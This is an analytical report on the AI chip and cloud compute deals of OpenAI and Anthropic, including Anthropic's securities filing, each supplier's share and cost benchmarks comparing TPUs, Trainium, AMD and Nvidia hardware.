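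OpenAI's commitment to consume Trainium capacity is worded more strongly than anything in its letter with Nvidia. It resembles a take-or-pay contract, though OpenAI and Amazon didn't call it one. The two companies also tied the capacity to demand from Amazon's own customers. Part of it will support Frontier, OpenAI's platform for businesses that build AI agents, and a service for running such agents on AWS. OpenAI may have chosen Trainium partly as a condition of selling through Amazon, so the deal is weaker evidence of OpenAI's opinion of the chip than Anthropic's ten-year commitment is of Anthropic's.

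Judging by the price, OpenAI will probably have much less than 2 gigawatts in the early years. Spread evenly over eight years, $100 billion is $12.5 billion a year, or $6.25 billion for each of the 2 gigawatts. That is below Epoch AI's $8.5 billion for a gigawatt of GB200 racks. Trainium is cheaper, but Amazon also has to make a profit.

Cerebras is OpenAI's smallest supplier. It makes each chip from an entire silicon wafer, which keeps more of a model's data close to the processor and lets the model answer very quickly. The companies announced 750 megawatts of computing capacity in January 2026, to arrive in stages through 2028, and OpenAI started using the hardware a few weeks later.

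### The plan to buy Google's TPUs

On 28 October 2026, The Information first reported that OpenAI intends to buy TPUs from Google, in *OpenAI, a Longtime Nvidia Customer, Plans to Buy Google’s AI Chips*. It could not learn the financial terms. Bloomberg's version, published in Deccan Chronicle as *OpenAI Plans to Buy Google’s Chips as Part of Its AI Build-Out* (2026), relies on one unnamed person, who knew of no final terms. OpenAI and Google declined to comment. The plan has no reported size, date or chip generation, so it adds nothing to a total in gigawatts.

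News outlets reported in June 2025 that OpenAI had begun to use TPUs, but OpenAI replied that it was testing some of them and had no plans to deploy them at scale, which is a reason for caution about the new report. The purchase it describes would go further than testing. Google began selling TPUs directly to some customers in 2026, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI，计划采购谷歌TPU* (2026), so OpenAI could put them in buildings that Google doesn't run.

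### Chips behind the cloud contracts

Until recently, if one of OpenAI's cloud contracts didn't name a chip, it was fairly safe to assume the chip was Nvidia's. OpenAI's February statement lists Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell systems already running for it at Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in Nvidia's GPUs. That assumption is becoming less safe at the larger clouds.

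Microsoft is expected to buy 40% of the Jalapeño chips, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Broadcom unveil "Jalapeño," a custom chip built for LLM inference*. OpenAI is keeping the chip for its own use, so Microsoft would presumably install it to serve OpenAI. If Microsoft took the same share of the whole 10-gigawatt Broadcom deal, 4 gigawatts would be in its data centres. An analyst who counted OpenAI's spending at Microsoft as Nvidia capacity and then added Broadcom's 10 gigawatts would count those 4 gigawatts twice.

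Capacity from AWS could be either Trainium or Nvidia GPUs, and Amazon is still buying many Nvidia GPUs. On the August call, Kress announced that AWS would deploy another 2 million of them by mid-2028.

On 27 October 2026, a day before the news of OpenAI's TPU plan, Oracle (2026) announced that it would rent out TPUs through its cloud. Google had been the only hyperscaler to offer them. The first are due in 2027, with more over several years. EconoTimes' *Google Plans to Bring Its TPU Chips to Oracle Cloud in 2027* (2026) notes that the companies have not disclosed the capacity, the prices or the TPU models. Oracle also plans to install Cerebras chips and Jalapeno, according to CNBC reporting cited in CBINEWS' *Oracle云引入谷歌TPU，并打通ChatGPT集成* (2026).

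So the 10 gigawatts that Cembalest listed under Stargate in June could include four kinds of accelerator, depending on what Oracle installs. Oracle can't decide at the last minute, because the systems need different buildings. For instance, a Vera Rubin rack draws almost three times as much power as a TPU system, and TPUs exchange data over Google's own optical links. But Oracle can sign a lease years before it fits out the data hall, and OpenAI may choose different chips in that time. If OpenAI's TPUs go into Oracle's buildings, the same capacity could be counted twice, as a Google sale and as an Oracle lease.

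The Ohio campus has a similar gap. OpenAI has agreed to secure 8 gigawatts there, but Nvidia counts only 4.25 of them, even though its announcement says it is the campus's exclusive supplier of computing equipment. Until Nvidia exercises its option, no one's total includes chips for the other 3.75 gigawatts.

### Nvidia's share of OpenAI's total

The table sets out the chip deals by supplier and leaves out general cloud contracts, which would count some capacity twice.

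| Supplier | Chip | Size | Delivery | Commitment | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, 2025 letter | Vera Rubin first | 10 GW | First gigawatt in second half of 2026 | Letter of intent | Abandoned in February 2026 |
| Nvidia, 2026 deals | Vera Rubin and later | 12 GW, with an option that would make it 16 | Through 2030, Ohio from 2028 | Mix of existing and planned commitments | Vera Rubin shipping since August |
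| AMD | MI450 and later | 6 GW | From second half of 2026 | Agreement, with share warrants | First gigawatt due to start by year-end |
| Broadcom | Jalapeno and later | 10 GW | Late 2026 to end of 2029 | Term sheet for racks in 2025 | A limited number of systems due by year-end |
| Amazon | Trainium3 and Trainium4 | 2 GW | Part of an eight-year contract | Commitment to consume | Trainium4 due in 2027 |
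| Cerebras | Wafer-sized chip | 0.75 GW | In stages through 2028 | Agreement | In use |
| Google | TPU | Unknown | Unknown | Reported plan | No final terms known in October |

OpenAI's three deals of autumn 2025 totaled 26 gigawatts, of which Nvidia accounted for 10, or 38%. The total rises to 30.75 gigawatts if Nvidia's newer figure of 12 replaces the 10 in the letter and Amazon's Trainium and Cerebras are added. Nvidia's share is then 39%, Broadcom's 33%, AMD's 20%, Amazon's 7% and Cerebras's 2%.

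Between those two results, Nvidia's share fell and then rose. After the letter lapsed in February, the only new Nvidia capacity with a published size was the 5 gigawatts of Vera Rubin, or 21% of the 23.75-gigawatt total. The August announcements raised Nvidia's share to 39%. If Nvidia takes up the Ohio option, its share will rise to 46%. A TPU purchase of, say, 5 gigawatts would lower it from 39% to 34%.

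The calculation may overstate Nvidia's share of the new capacity, because Nvidia's 12 gigawatts could include GPUs that OpenAI already runs, while the AMD and Broadcom figures cover only new hardware. If 2 of the 12 gigawatts are already in service, Nvidia's share is 10 out of 28.75 gigawatts, or 35%. The deals also end in different years, so OpenAI might not have all of this capacity running at the same time.

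The match with J.P. Morgan's 39% is partly chance, since that count also covers Anthropic. But Nvidia's August figures explain the 15.6 gigawatts inferred for Nvidia in Cembalest's count better than the old letter does. OpenAI's 12 gigawatts would leave 3.6 for Anthropic and any other lab he included, while adding the Ohio option to OpenAI's 12 would account for the full 15.6 without any other lab. Either way, his result doesn't have to depend on the abandoned letter.

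### More suppliers, or less Nvidia

OpenAI's main explanation for having so many suppliers is the amount of computing it needs. "We're going to need a lot of compute," Ho told Axios, naming Jalapeno, Cerebras, Nvidia and AMD as sources. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said Jalapeno would help make AI faster, more reliable and more affordable. In the Amazon announcement, OpenAI stressed lower costs.

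Journalists add that OpenAI wants to depend less on Nvidia, a motive missing from these statements. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) lists this among the chip's aims, and 凤凰网 mentions that relying on a single company weakens a buyer's bargaining position and puts its supply at risk. According to Edwards, Reuters reported in February that OpenAI had been looking for alternatives to Nvidia's chips since 2025. OpenAI has good reason to be tactful about this in public, because Nvidia is both a shareholder and its largest chip supplier.

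OpenAI's planned purchases of Nvidia's chips have risen overall as it has made other deals, which suggests that it isn't replacing Nvidia. The plan fell from the 10 gigawatts in the letter to 5 over six months, while OpenAI added deals with Amazon and Cerebras. It then rose to 12, two months after OpenAI had shown a working chip of its own. Shortages may also help explain the other deals, since even a lab that wanted only Nvidia's chips would have trouble getting enough of them. Kress told investors that customers' forecasts implied a doubling of growth in the next fiscal year, but that shortages would hold revenue growth to about 70%.

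Nvidia's share of OpenAI's computing can shrink even if Nvidia sells OpenAI far more chips than before. OpenAI developed nearly all of its main models on Nvidia's GPUs, so a share of around 39% of planned capacity would be a large drop, even if all the planned Nvidia capacity is built.

The drop should be greatest in inference. Jalapeno can't train new models and Cerebras's hardware is meant for fast responses, so training stays mostly with Nvidia unless AMD's GPUs, Trainium or TPUs take some of it. Nvidia will still do a lot of inference, since 3 of the 5 gigawatts that OpenAI took from it in February are for running models.

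## What Anthropic's securities filing shows

Anthropic has disclosed far more about its compute contracts than OpenAI has, because it had to file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, to sell shares to the public in November 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on 26 October, and its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), under SEC registration number 333-299633, followed on 17 November. The sale closed on 20 November. Investors bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026), for a total of about $93.5 billion.

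### Why a prospectus is stronger evidence than a press release

An S-1 is mostly a prospectus, the document that tells investors what they are buying. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue the company for their losses if the S-1 was misleading on an important point, without having to prove that anyone meant to mislead them. The directors and the banks that sell the shares are also liable unless they can show they checked it with reasonable care. By contrast, investors misled by a press release generally have to prove that the company acted knowingly or recklessly.

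SEC rules also require companies to disclose information that press releases tend to leave out, including large contractual obligations, the main risks and copies of important contracts. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic attached 33 exhibits, including a chip lease. The rules let a company black out terms that are confidential and not material. Anthropic withheld the price per pod of chips and some capacity figures, so the filing is better evidence about dollar amounts than about capacity in gigawatts.

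The prospectus also doesn't name every supplier. *Adding it Up: Four of Eighteen Ties Are Named on Both Sides* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared the prospectus with the filings of Anthropic's partners and found 18 relationships, only four of which both sides name. For example, the cloud company Akamai has disclosed a commitment of about $11.6 billion from Anthropic but doesn't appear in Anthropic's prospectus.

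### The total, and why earlier totals were lower

Anthropic's second amendment to its securities filing, dated 10 November, lists $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing and related infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026, and $451.6 billion, half of the total, falls due before the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest falls due from 2031 to 2045.

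Several smaller totals are also in circulation. They come from different versions of the filing and cover different deals.

| Total | Version of the filing | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $518 billion | Confidential draft, reported in September | Six partners |
| $542–567 billion | First public version, 26 October | $417 billion of agreements, plus later TPU capacity |
| Up to $750 billion | Draft and first public version | Cloud contracts and chip leases |
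| $895.4 billion | First amendment, 2 November | All purchase commitments and leases |
| $900.9 billion | Second amendment, 10 November | The same, updated |

The $518 billion total comes from a Reuters report, which KSL published as *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. It consists of $161.2 billion for Broadcom, $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, up to $84.5 billion for SpaceX, $31.4 billion for Microsoft and more than $20 billion for AMD. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* has almost the same total.

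Anthropic has since raised the figures for Google, Microsoft and SpaceX by about $60 billion in total. The six-partner sum also leaves out Akamai and two smaller clouds, Nscale and Lambda, from which Anthropic agreed to rent up to $86 billion of Nvidia's chips, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in TheStreet Pro's *More on Circular AI Financing*. With these changes, the named deals come to about $676 billion. If the official total includes the SpaceX deals in full, the named deals leave about $225 billion of it unaccounted for. Much of that is probably data-centre space, since some of Anthropic's agreements last 20 years and the schedule runs to 2045.

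Forlini (2026) calculated the $542–567 billion total in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, but left out the chip leases she describes in the same article. For most purposes, $900.9 billion is the best figure because it is Anthropic's own and the most complete.

### What Anthropic can cancel

About 80% of the $518 billion was non-cancelable or payable regardless of use, according to Reuters. The Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft contracts make up that share of the total. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) tracked $671.5 billion of contracts for Anthropic by mid-November. It classed $441.7 billion, about two-thirds, as non-cancelable and another $218 billion as partly cancelable. It listed $730.4 billion for OpenAI, mostly with no disclosed cancellation terms.

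Anthropic can end its "non-cancelable" contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft if the supplier commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it. It can't end them just because it needs less computing than it expected. This makes them close to the take-or-pay contracts described earlier, and few of OpenAI's deals are known to be as firm.

### Google and Broadcom

Anthropic gets TPUs in two ways. The first is renting cloud capacity from Google, under a contract signed in March 2026 and amended several times through October. The contract requires Anthropic to spend at least $121.3 billion between April 2026 and July 2033 and to pay any shortfall, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). The minimum was $114.5 billion in the first public version of the filing, a week earlier.

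This is much less than the $200 billion over five years that the press had reported, which Cembalest used in June to estimate 2 gigawatts. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) notes that it is unclear whether the two figures cover the same agreements. Spread evenly, the minimum is about $16.5 billion a year, which would pay for about 0.85 gigawatts at Cembalest's rental price. Anthropic can spend more than the minimum.

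Anthropic also leases TPU systems from Broadcom on five-year leases totaling $161.2 billion. Neither company can cancel them unless the other defaults. Broadcom will accept notes instead of cash for up to $42 billion of the rent, at 9% interest. Forlini puts the lease payments at $125.2 billion without interest. That is almost exactly the present value of $161.2 billion spread over five years at a 9% discount rate, so the two figures probably describe the same leases.

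At Bernstein's prices, the TPU systems for one gigawatt cost about $26.3 billion, so the $125.2 billion would buy roughly 4.8 gigawatts. That is more than the 3.5 gigawatts the companies announced in April for 2027 onwards. On its September earnings call, Broadcom forecast that Anthropic would need 5 gigawatts in 2027 and 10 in 2028, according to 22V Research (2026). The leases seem to cover only the 2027 forecast.

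Some of the rest may come from a further purchase of TPU capacity from Google and other providers, for delivery between 2028 and 2031. Anthropic estimates it will pay $125–150 billion for this, depending on price, how much arrives and whether the suppliers meet certain conditions. It leaves the purchase out of its table of commitments, so the $900.9 billion doesn't include it.

### Amazon

In April 2026 Anthropic signed a contract with Amazon that runs from May 2026 to April 2036 and has a minimum of $110.0 billion. The announced capacity was up to 5 gigawatts of Trainium chips, according to InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude*.

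The minimum is too small to pay for all 5 gigawatts. It averages $11 billion a year, while Epoch AI puts the cost of a gigawatt of GB200 racks at $8.5 billion. If Trainium costs 40% less, as its most favourable users report for custom chips, $11 billion covers a little over 2 gigawatts. Anthropic may well take all 5, but it hasn't promised to pay for them, which could help explain the small Trainium share in J.P. Morgan's count.

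### Microsoft, SpaceX and the smaller clouds

Most of Anthropic's other capacity runs on Nvidia's GPUs. Its contract with Microsoft dates from November 2025, when the two companies and Nvidia announced $30 billion of spending on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and up to a gigawatt of Nvidia systems. The contract's minimum is now $44.9 billion, from November 2026 to mid-2033. Anthropic can cancel individual blocks of capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver. This right is important because Microsoft told investors in October that some of the GPU capacity it rents from others was arriving late.

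The SpaceX deals have grown fastest. SpaceX's prospectus, which Willison (2026) quotes, describes agreements from May 2026 under which Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or about $45 billion in all. By late October the maximum was $120.5 billion. Anthropic expects to have all the capacity in December 2026 and to pay about $3.1 billion a month for it.

Very little of that money is guaranteed. The periods in which neither side can cancel end in January and March 2027, and after that either can leave on 90 days' notice. If Anthropic gave notice at the end of March, it would owe about $22 billion for the seven months from December to June, less than a fifth of the headline figure. Anthropic could also lose the capacity at short notice if SpaceX cancelled. SpaceX trains its own Grok models at the same Memphis data centres.

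The SpaceX capacity costs $3.1 billion a month, or about $37 billion a year. Short deals cost around $40 billion per gigawatt a year, so SpaceX is probably supplying a little over 0.9 gigawatts, three times what Cembalest listed in June. In *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, Kahn (2026) puts Anthropic's cloud purchases at $475 billion or more, which matches the total for the four large clouds in the October filing plus Nscale and Lambda.

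### AMD

AMD will supply capacity that Anthropic expects to be worth more than $20 billion, and will buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares. The deal covers 2 gigawatts of MI450 chips, according to Park (2026) in *Anthropic’s $965B IPO Path Runs Through Seven Compute Corridors Across Three Continents*. Bernstein estimates that 2 gigawatts of AMD's systems would cost about $71 billion to build, including the data centres, so the $20 billion is probably either a first instalment or a few years' rent.

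### How much of this is for TPUs

Reports that about $400 billion of Anthropic's commitments involve TPUs trace back to *Google’s TPU Moment, with OpenAI, Oracle & Anthropic* (Parekh, 2026). It adds together the Broadcom leases, Google's minimum of $114.5 billion and the $125–150 billion of later purchases, which total $401–426 billion. With the newer Google minimum, the total is $408–433 billion.

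The figures do add up to $400 billion, but only the Broadcom leases are both firm and certain to be for TPUs. Google's minimum is firm, but the filing doesn't specify how much of it is for TPUs, and Google also rents out Nvidia's GPUs. The later purchases are for TPUs, but the amount is an estimate and isn't included in the official total of $900.9 billion. Dividing $400 billion by that total would therefore overstate the TPU share. With the later purchases added to the total, TPUs make up 40–41%.

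That denominator also includes a lot of money not known to be for a particular chip. The next table uses only the agreements that can be matched to a chip. It assumes that everything from Google is for TPUs, everything from Amazon is for Trainium and everything from Microsoft is for Nvidia's GPUs. It excludes the later TPU purchases.

| Chips | Agreements | Full value | Share | Largely non-cancelable | Share |
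|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU | Broadcom, Google | $282.5 billion | 43% | $282.5 billion | 65% |
| Nvidia GPUs | SpaceX, Nscale, Lambda, Microsoft | $251.4 billion | 38% | $44.9 billion | 10% |
| Trainium | Amazon | $110.0 billion | 17% | $110.0 billion | 25% |
| AMD GPUs | AMD | $20 billion | 3% | Not known | – |

Adding the later purchases would raise the TPU share of the full value to 52–53%.

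Nvidia accounts for 38% of what Anthropic may spend on these agreements, including cancelable deals, but 10% of what it can't easily avoid spending. The 10% figure is probably a little low, because it excludes the firm months of the SpaceX deals and all of the Nscale and Lambda rentals, which may be partly firm. If those rentals were entirely firm, Nvidia's share would be 25% and TPUs' would be 54%.

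Nvidia's share is smaller in gigawatts than in dollars because short rentals cost more per gigawatt. SpaceX supplies about 0.9 gigawatts and Microsoft up to 1. Nscale and Lambda would add 0.9 to 1.7 if their contracts are priced like most long contracts and last five years, which is a guess. The total is 2.8 to 3.6 gigawatts, compared with about 5.7 for the TPUs. This also agrees with the reconstruction of J.P. Morgan's count, in which OpenAI's deals leave 3.6 gigawatts of Nvidia's chips for other labs.

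AMD's deal with Anthropic fits that reconstruction less well. It brings the two labs' AMD orders to 8 gigawatts, which would raise Nvidia's implied capacity to about 21 gigawatts. Known Nvidia deals total close to that only if Cembalest also counted the option in Ohio. He may instead have left out Anthropic's AMD chips.

### One model on four kinds of chip

Anthropic describes a "proprietary orchestration layer" that decides which work runs on which chips. It covers Trainium, TPUs, and Nvidia and AMD GPUs, and Anthropic says it took "years of significant investment to build". According to the filing, the system lowers costs and makes Anthropic less dependent on any one supplier.

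A scheduling system can move a job to whichever suitable chip is free, but each kind of chip still needs its own tuned code, and the filing gives no figures for how well Claude runs on one kind compared with another. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's IPO S-1 quietly undermines Nvidia's AI chip dominance* (2026), a summary of a Bloomberg podcast, therefore overstates what such a system can do when it concludes that Anthropic is presenting its compute as interchangeable across vendors. Anthropic's spending commitments are also much harder to move between vendors than its software. If Nvidia's next GPU turned out to be twice as good as a TPU, Anthropic could move some work to it but would still owe Google and Broadcom $282.5 billion.

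Anthropic acknowledges this dependence in the risk section. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are its suppliers, as well as its investors, customers, distributors and competitors. Anthropic warns that these companies could "prioritize their own compute needs" when chips are short, that they might learn about its plans from its orders, and that their interests "may not be fully aligned" with its own. It would suffer if a supplier cut its capacity, raised the price or ended a contract. The figures in the table support this concern, although risk sections tend to list even remote risks. Google and Broadcom account for almost two-thirds of the largely non-cancelable spending in the table, and both depend on the same chip.

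Anthropic is responding with a programme called Anthropic Direct, in which partners find the land, power and buildings and run the sites, while Anthropic leases the computing equipment itself instead of renting it through a rival's cloud. The programme should take "a growing share" of Anthropic's spending. It makes Anthropic less dependent on the three clouds, but does little to reduce its dependence on Google's chip as long as most of the equipment is TPUs from Broadcom.

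### Moving towards Nvidia

Anthropic took money from Google and Amazon in 2023 and 2024 and trained its models partly on their chips, so it never depended on Nvidia as OpenAI did. J.P. Morgan's analysis obscures this difference by counting the two labs together. Of the about 12.8 gigawatts of Anthropic capacity in Cembalest's June chart, only SpaceX's 0.3 gigawatts clearly used Nvidia chips.

Most of what Anthropic has added since then runs on Nvidia's GPUs. Between the draft that Reuters saw and the version of 26 October, its maximum spending with SpaceX rose by $36 billion. Its minimum spending rose by $13.5 billion with Microsoft and $3.4 billion with Google, and didn't change with Amazon. It's fair to say that both labs are diversifying, but OpenAI started with Nvidia and is adding almost every other supplier, while Anthropic is adding Nvidia and AMD to Google and Amazon.

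Speed seems to be the main reason for Anthropic's SpaceX deals, since SpaceX already had its GPUs running, whereas most of the Broadcom TPUs arrive from 2027. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term commitments, about half of its total compute and infrastructure bill, and this compute "currently costs significantly more" than comparable long-term capacity, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The extra cost helped turn an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter into a loss of $567 million in the third. Anthropic may let the SpaceX deals lapse once its TPUs are running, and its Nvidia share would then fall again.

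### Bargaining power over Nvidia

A lab that can use other chips may get better terms from Nvidia even if it keeps buying Nvidia's. Suppose a lab can do a year's work on TPUs for $20 billion, but would have to spend another $5 billion moving its software. It will pay Nvidia up to $25 billion for the same work. If its models already run on both chips, moving costs almost nothing and it will pay Nvidia no more than $20 billion. Bernstein assumes a profit margin of about 70% on Nvidia's GPUs, which would leave Nvidia plenty of room to cut its price to keep the order. Nvidia has a reason to do so only if it believes the lab could switch, and that is hard to doubt when a filing shows $282.5 billion of spending with the suppliers of a rival chip.

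Liang (2026) makes this argument about the S-1 in *Anthropic's multi-platform AI strategy pressures Nvidia pricing power*. The best example so far is from 2025, when OpenAI began to rent TPUs and Nvidia "sprang into action", in Parekh's words. Nvidia and OpenAI then made a new deal, and OpenAI said it had no plans to use TPUs at scale. This fits the argument, but OpenAI was short of computing power at the time and might have signed with Nvidia anyway.

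Nvidia's visible concessions have been financial support for its customers rather than lower list prices. It bought $30 billion of OpenAI's shares and guaranteed part of the Ohio lease, and it agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. This support lowers a lab's costs much as a discount would, but doesn't give every other customer a reason to ask for the same price. Nvidia also gets shares in return, so only part of the money is a concession.

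No published evidence shows that either lab pays less per GPU because it has alternatives to Nvidia. Anthropic's prices are blacked out or missing from the filing, and in the third quarter it paid well above long-term rates for capacity it needed at once, which suggests the opposite. As long as Nvidia's GPUs are scarce, Nvidia can sell any that Anthropic turns down to someone else. Anthropic's alternatives should help it more in negotiations with Nvidia once supply catches up. Its Nvidia and AMD capacity already gives it somewhere to go if Google, Broadcom or Amazon asks for too much when the present contracts end.

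## Benchmarks and the cost of moving software off Nvidia chips

Another company's chip gives a lab bargaining power over Nvidia only if the chip can do the same work at a competitive cost. OpenAI and Anthropic signed most of their large deals before outsiders had published any tests of Google's newest TPU or Amazon's Trainium3, so they must have relied on their own measurements. In public results released between August and November 2026, the TPU and Trainium matched or beat Nvidia's Blackwell generation on cost for many inference jobs. AMD's results depended heavily on the software.

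### How an inference benchmark works

An inference benchmark runs the same model and the same requests on different chips and measures how much output each chip produces. The result also depends on the number format. FP8 stores each number in eight bits and FP4 in four, so a chip built for FP4 can fetch and multiply about twice as many numbers in the same time. FP4's coarser rounding can make the model's answers slightly worse, so if one chip is tested in FP4 and another in FP8, their answers may differ in quality as well as speed.

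Benchmarks plot tokens per second for each user against tokens per second for each chip as a curve, because operators can trade one for the other. A chip that serves hundreds of users at once fetches the model's weights once for all of them, which raises its total output, but each user waits longer for the next token. Dividing a chip's hourly cost by its hourly output at any point on the curve gives the cost per token at that point.

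SemiAnalysis runs InferenceX, an open-source benchmark suite that covers most of the chips in the labs' deals. *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, September 2026) published the first InferenceX results for TPUv7, also called Ironwood. It estimates that the chip costs Google $1.03 an hour to own and run. At 20 tokens per second per user, each chip handled 9,364 tokens a second, counting both prompts and answers. That is 33.7 million tokens an hour, so a million tokens cost Google about 3.1 cents.

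SemiAnalysis' *Internal vs external TCO* (total cost of ownership) explains that customers pay more because the supplier adds a profit margin. The published ratios imply that a TPU costs a customer about $1.21 an hour. The table compares the TPU with Nvidia's B200 and B300, the two Blackwell GPUs in the test. The customer's hourly costs and the costs per million tokens at the slower speed are calculated from those ratios.

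| Chip | Cost per hour | Tokens per second per chip, at 20 per user | Cost per million tokens, at 20 per user | Cost per million tokens, at 100 per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPUv7, customer's cost | $1.21 | 9,364 | $0.036 | $0.181 |
| B200 | $1.73 | 8,903 | $0.054 | $0.222 |
| B300 | $2.26 | 8,925 | $0.070 | $0.276 |

At the slower speed, the TPU delivers 50% more tokens per dollar than the B200 and 96% more than the B300. Almost all of that advantage comes from its lower price, since its output is only about 5% higher. At 100 tokens per second per user, the advantage shrinks to 23% over the B200 and 52% over the B300, and the B200 produces more tokens per chip than the TPU.

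### Google's TPU against Blackwell

The September test used one model, Qwen3.5 397B from the Chinese company Alibaba, with prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000. All the chips ran it in FP8. The 50% lead came when each system was handling 256 requests at once. At that load, TPU users waited an average of 5.4 seconds for the first token, compared with 3.8 on the B200 and 2.4 on the B300. When the operator aimed for a complete answer in 20 seconds, the TPU was only 8% cheaper than the B200. With a target of around 30 seconds, the B200 was slightly cheaper.

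The test also left out some things Nvidia's customers can do. TPUv7 doesn't support FP4 arithmetic, and Nvidia's GPUs kept their lead when they ran the model in FP4. Operators can also use disaggregated serving, which processes prompts on one group of chips and generates answers on another. In the middle of the range, a GB300 rack (72 linked B300-generation GPUs) using this method had an advantage of about 30% per dollar over TPUs without it. Google has used disaggregated serving for its own products for years, but the software for outside customers wasn't ready in September.

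By November it was, at least for Qwen. SemiAnalysis had also introduced a harder test called AgentX. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (*AgentX*, 2026) built it from 393 anonymised recordings of their firm's sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The benchmark replays the sessions with their original timing. Each turn adds to the conversation, so prompts get very long while answers stay short. In the runs with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, the median request had 88,000 input tokens and 413 output tokens. The system can reuse stored results for most of the input, so memory and data movement between chips matter more than in the older test.

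On 5 November Shan, Ibarra and Quilici (2026), in *The Iron(wood) Throne*, reported AgentX results for TPUv7 on four models.

| Model | Format on the TPU | TPUv7's performance per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 397B | FP8 | Ahead of GB300 in FP8 at every speed, level with GB300 in FP4 |
| GLM-5.2 | FP8 | 1.2 to 2.7 times B200, B300 and AMD's MI355X, but behind Nvidia in FP4 |
| Kimi K3 | 4-bit weights | 1.15 to 2.5 times GB200, B200, B300 and MI355X, close to GB300 |
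| Muse Spark Open | 4-bit weights | Competitive |

After the Qwen result, Nvidia quickly put engineers and large groups of AI agents to work on its software at night and at weekends, according to Shan and colleagues. Its first counter-submission, on GB300 in FP4, was 1.64 times worse per dollar than the TPU in FP8 across most of the curve. Elsewhere in the same article, they describe the two as level, so the gap probably changed as both sides tuned their software. They think Nvidia could regain a slight lead by using FP4, but not in FP8 on some models.

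Cembalest's November note includes a chart comparing the TPU with GB300. The data probably come from InferenceX, because SemiAnalysis describes it as the only inference benchmark to cover TPUv7, Vera Rubin, AMD's GPUs and OpenAI's Jalapeno. If so, the comparison depends heavily on the model and number format. The TPU has a clear lead over GB300 on Qwen in FP8, but not on Kimi K3, and on GLM-5.2 it loses to Nvidia chips running FP4.

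InferenceX is independent of the chipmakers, but Google's engineers tuned the TPU's code for the September results, and two firms that develop open-source serving software, Inferact and RadixArk, submitted the Kimi and Muse Spark results. SemiAnalysis publishes its test configurations and checks the accuracy of every result, so outsiders can examine the speeds. The hourly costs are harder to check because they come from a model that SemiAnalysis sells. At 100 tokens per second per user, the TPU's lead over the B200 would disappear if the TPU actually cost a customer about $1.48 an hour instead of $1.21.

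### Trainium and AMD

Amazon submitted its first Trainium3 results to AgentX on 25 November. *AWS Challenger* (Chen, Shan and Gao, 2026) found that the chip had better performance per dollar than every other accelerator except Vera Rubin, at every speed. *Amazon's Trainium3 Beats Nvidia's GB300 on Cost in New Agent Benchmark* (Faisal, 2026) reported that its performance per dollar was up to 2.28 times that of GB300. At that ratio, the same work would cost about 56% less; Amazon had claimed 30% on a different measure. Faisal writes that the comparison left out Vera Rubin, but SemiAnalysis, which ran it, names Vera Rubin as the exception. The results are a preview, and Trainium's time to first token still needs work.

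This is better evidence for Anthropic's choice of Trainium than Cembalest had in June, when he relied on the savings that the chips' owners reported. It also makes the 6% share in his November count seem less likely to reflect the chip's quality.

AMD's MI355X, the predecessor of the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic have ordered, is much harder to rank. Quilici and colleagues found Nvidia more than 20 times better on Qwen3.5 at 90 tokens per second per user, with both companies' chips running the open-source serving software SGLang. On GLM 5.3 at 150 tokens per second, Nvidia's lead was so large that its chips would have been cheaper to use even if AMD's had been free, because customers would still have had to pay for power and buildings.

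With ATOM, AMD's own serving software, the same chip beat GB300 per dollar on parts of the GLM curve. On Kimi K3 it also beat GB300 racks running vLLM, another open-source program, for answers that took 40 to 60 seconds. Most AI companies don't want to use ATOM because it lacks features they need. One cause of AMD's trouble was that, until a recent version, ROCm, its counterpart to CUDA, had no function for copying stored results between the GPU and ordinary memory in batches, so software had to copy them one at a time.

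These gaps matter less to frontier labs than to most customers, because a frontier lab can afford to write its own serving software. By July 2026, OpenAI had run GPT-class models on AMD's newer Helios racks for three months, according to Fierce Network's *AMD launches full-stack AI compute for agentic era*. AMD (2026) claims that the GPU in those racks, the MI455X, has up to 34 times the throughput of the MI355X, but the MI455X had not yet appeared in AgentX in August.

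### Training

There is less public evidence about training. MLPerf Training, the industry's main benchmark, measures how long a system takes to train a model to a set quality. Google (2026) published ten results in the 16 November round, on Ironwood TPUs and Nvidia's Grace Blackwell GPUs. Companies submit their own results under common rules. The results don't include prices, so they don't show which chip trains a model more cheaply.

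The labs' own practice is more informative. Google trained Gemini 3 entirely on TPUs, and Anthropic relied mostly on TPUs and Trainium for Claude 4.5 Opus, according to The Decoder. SemiAnalysis reports that Anthropic uses its TPUs mainly for training. A lab can therefore almost certainly train a leading model without Nvidia, though both companies had years of experience with the chips they used.

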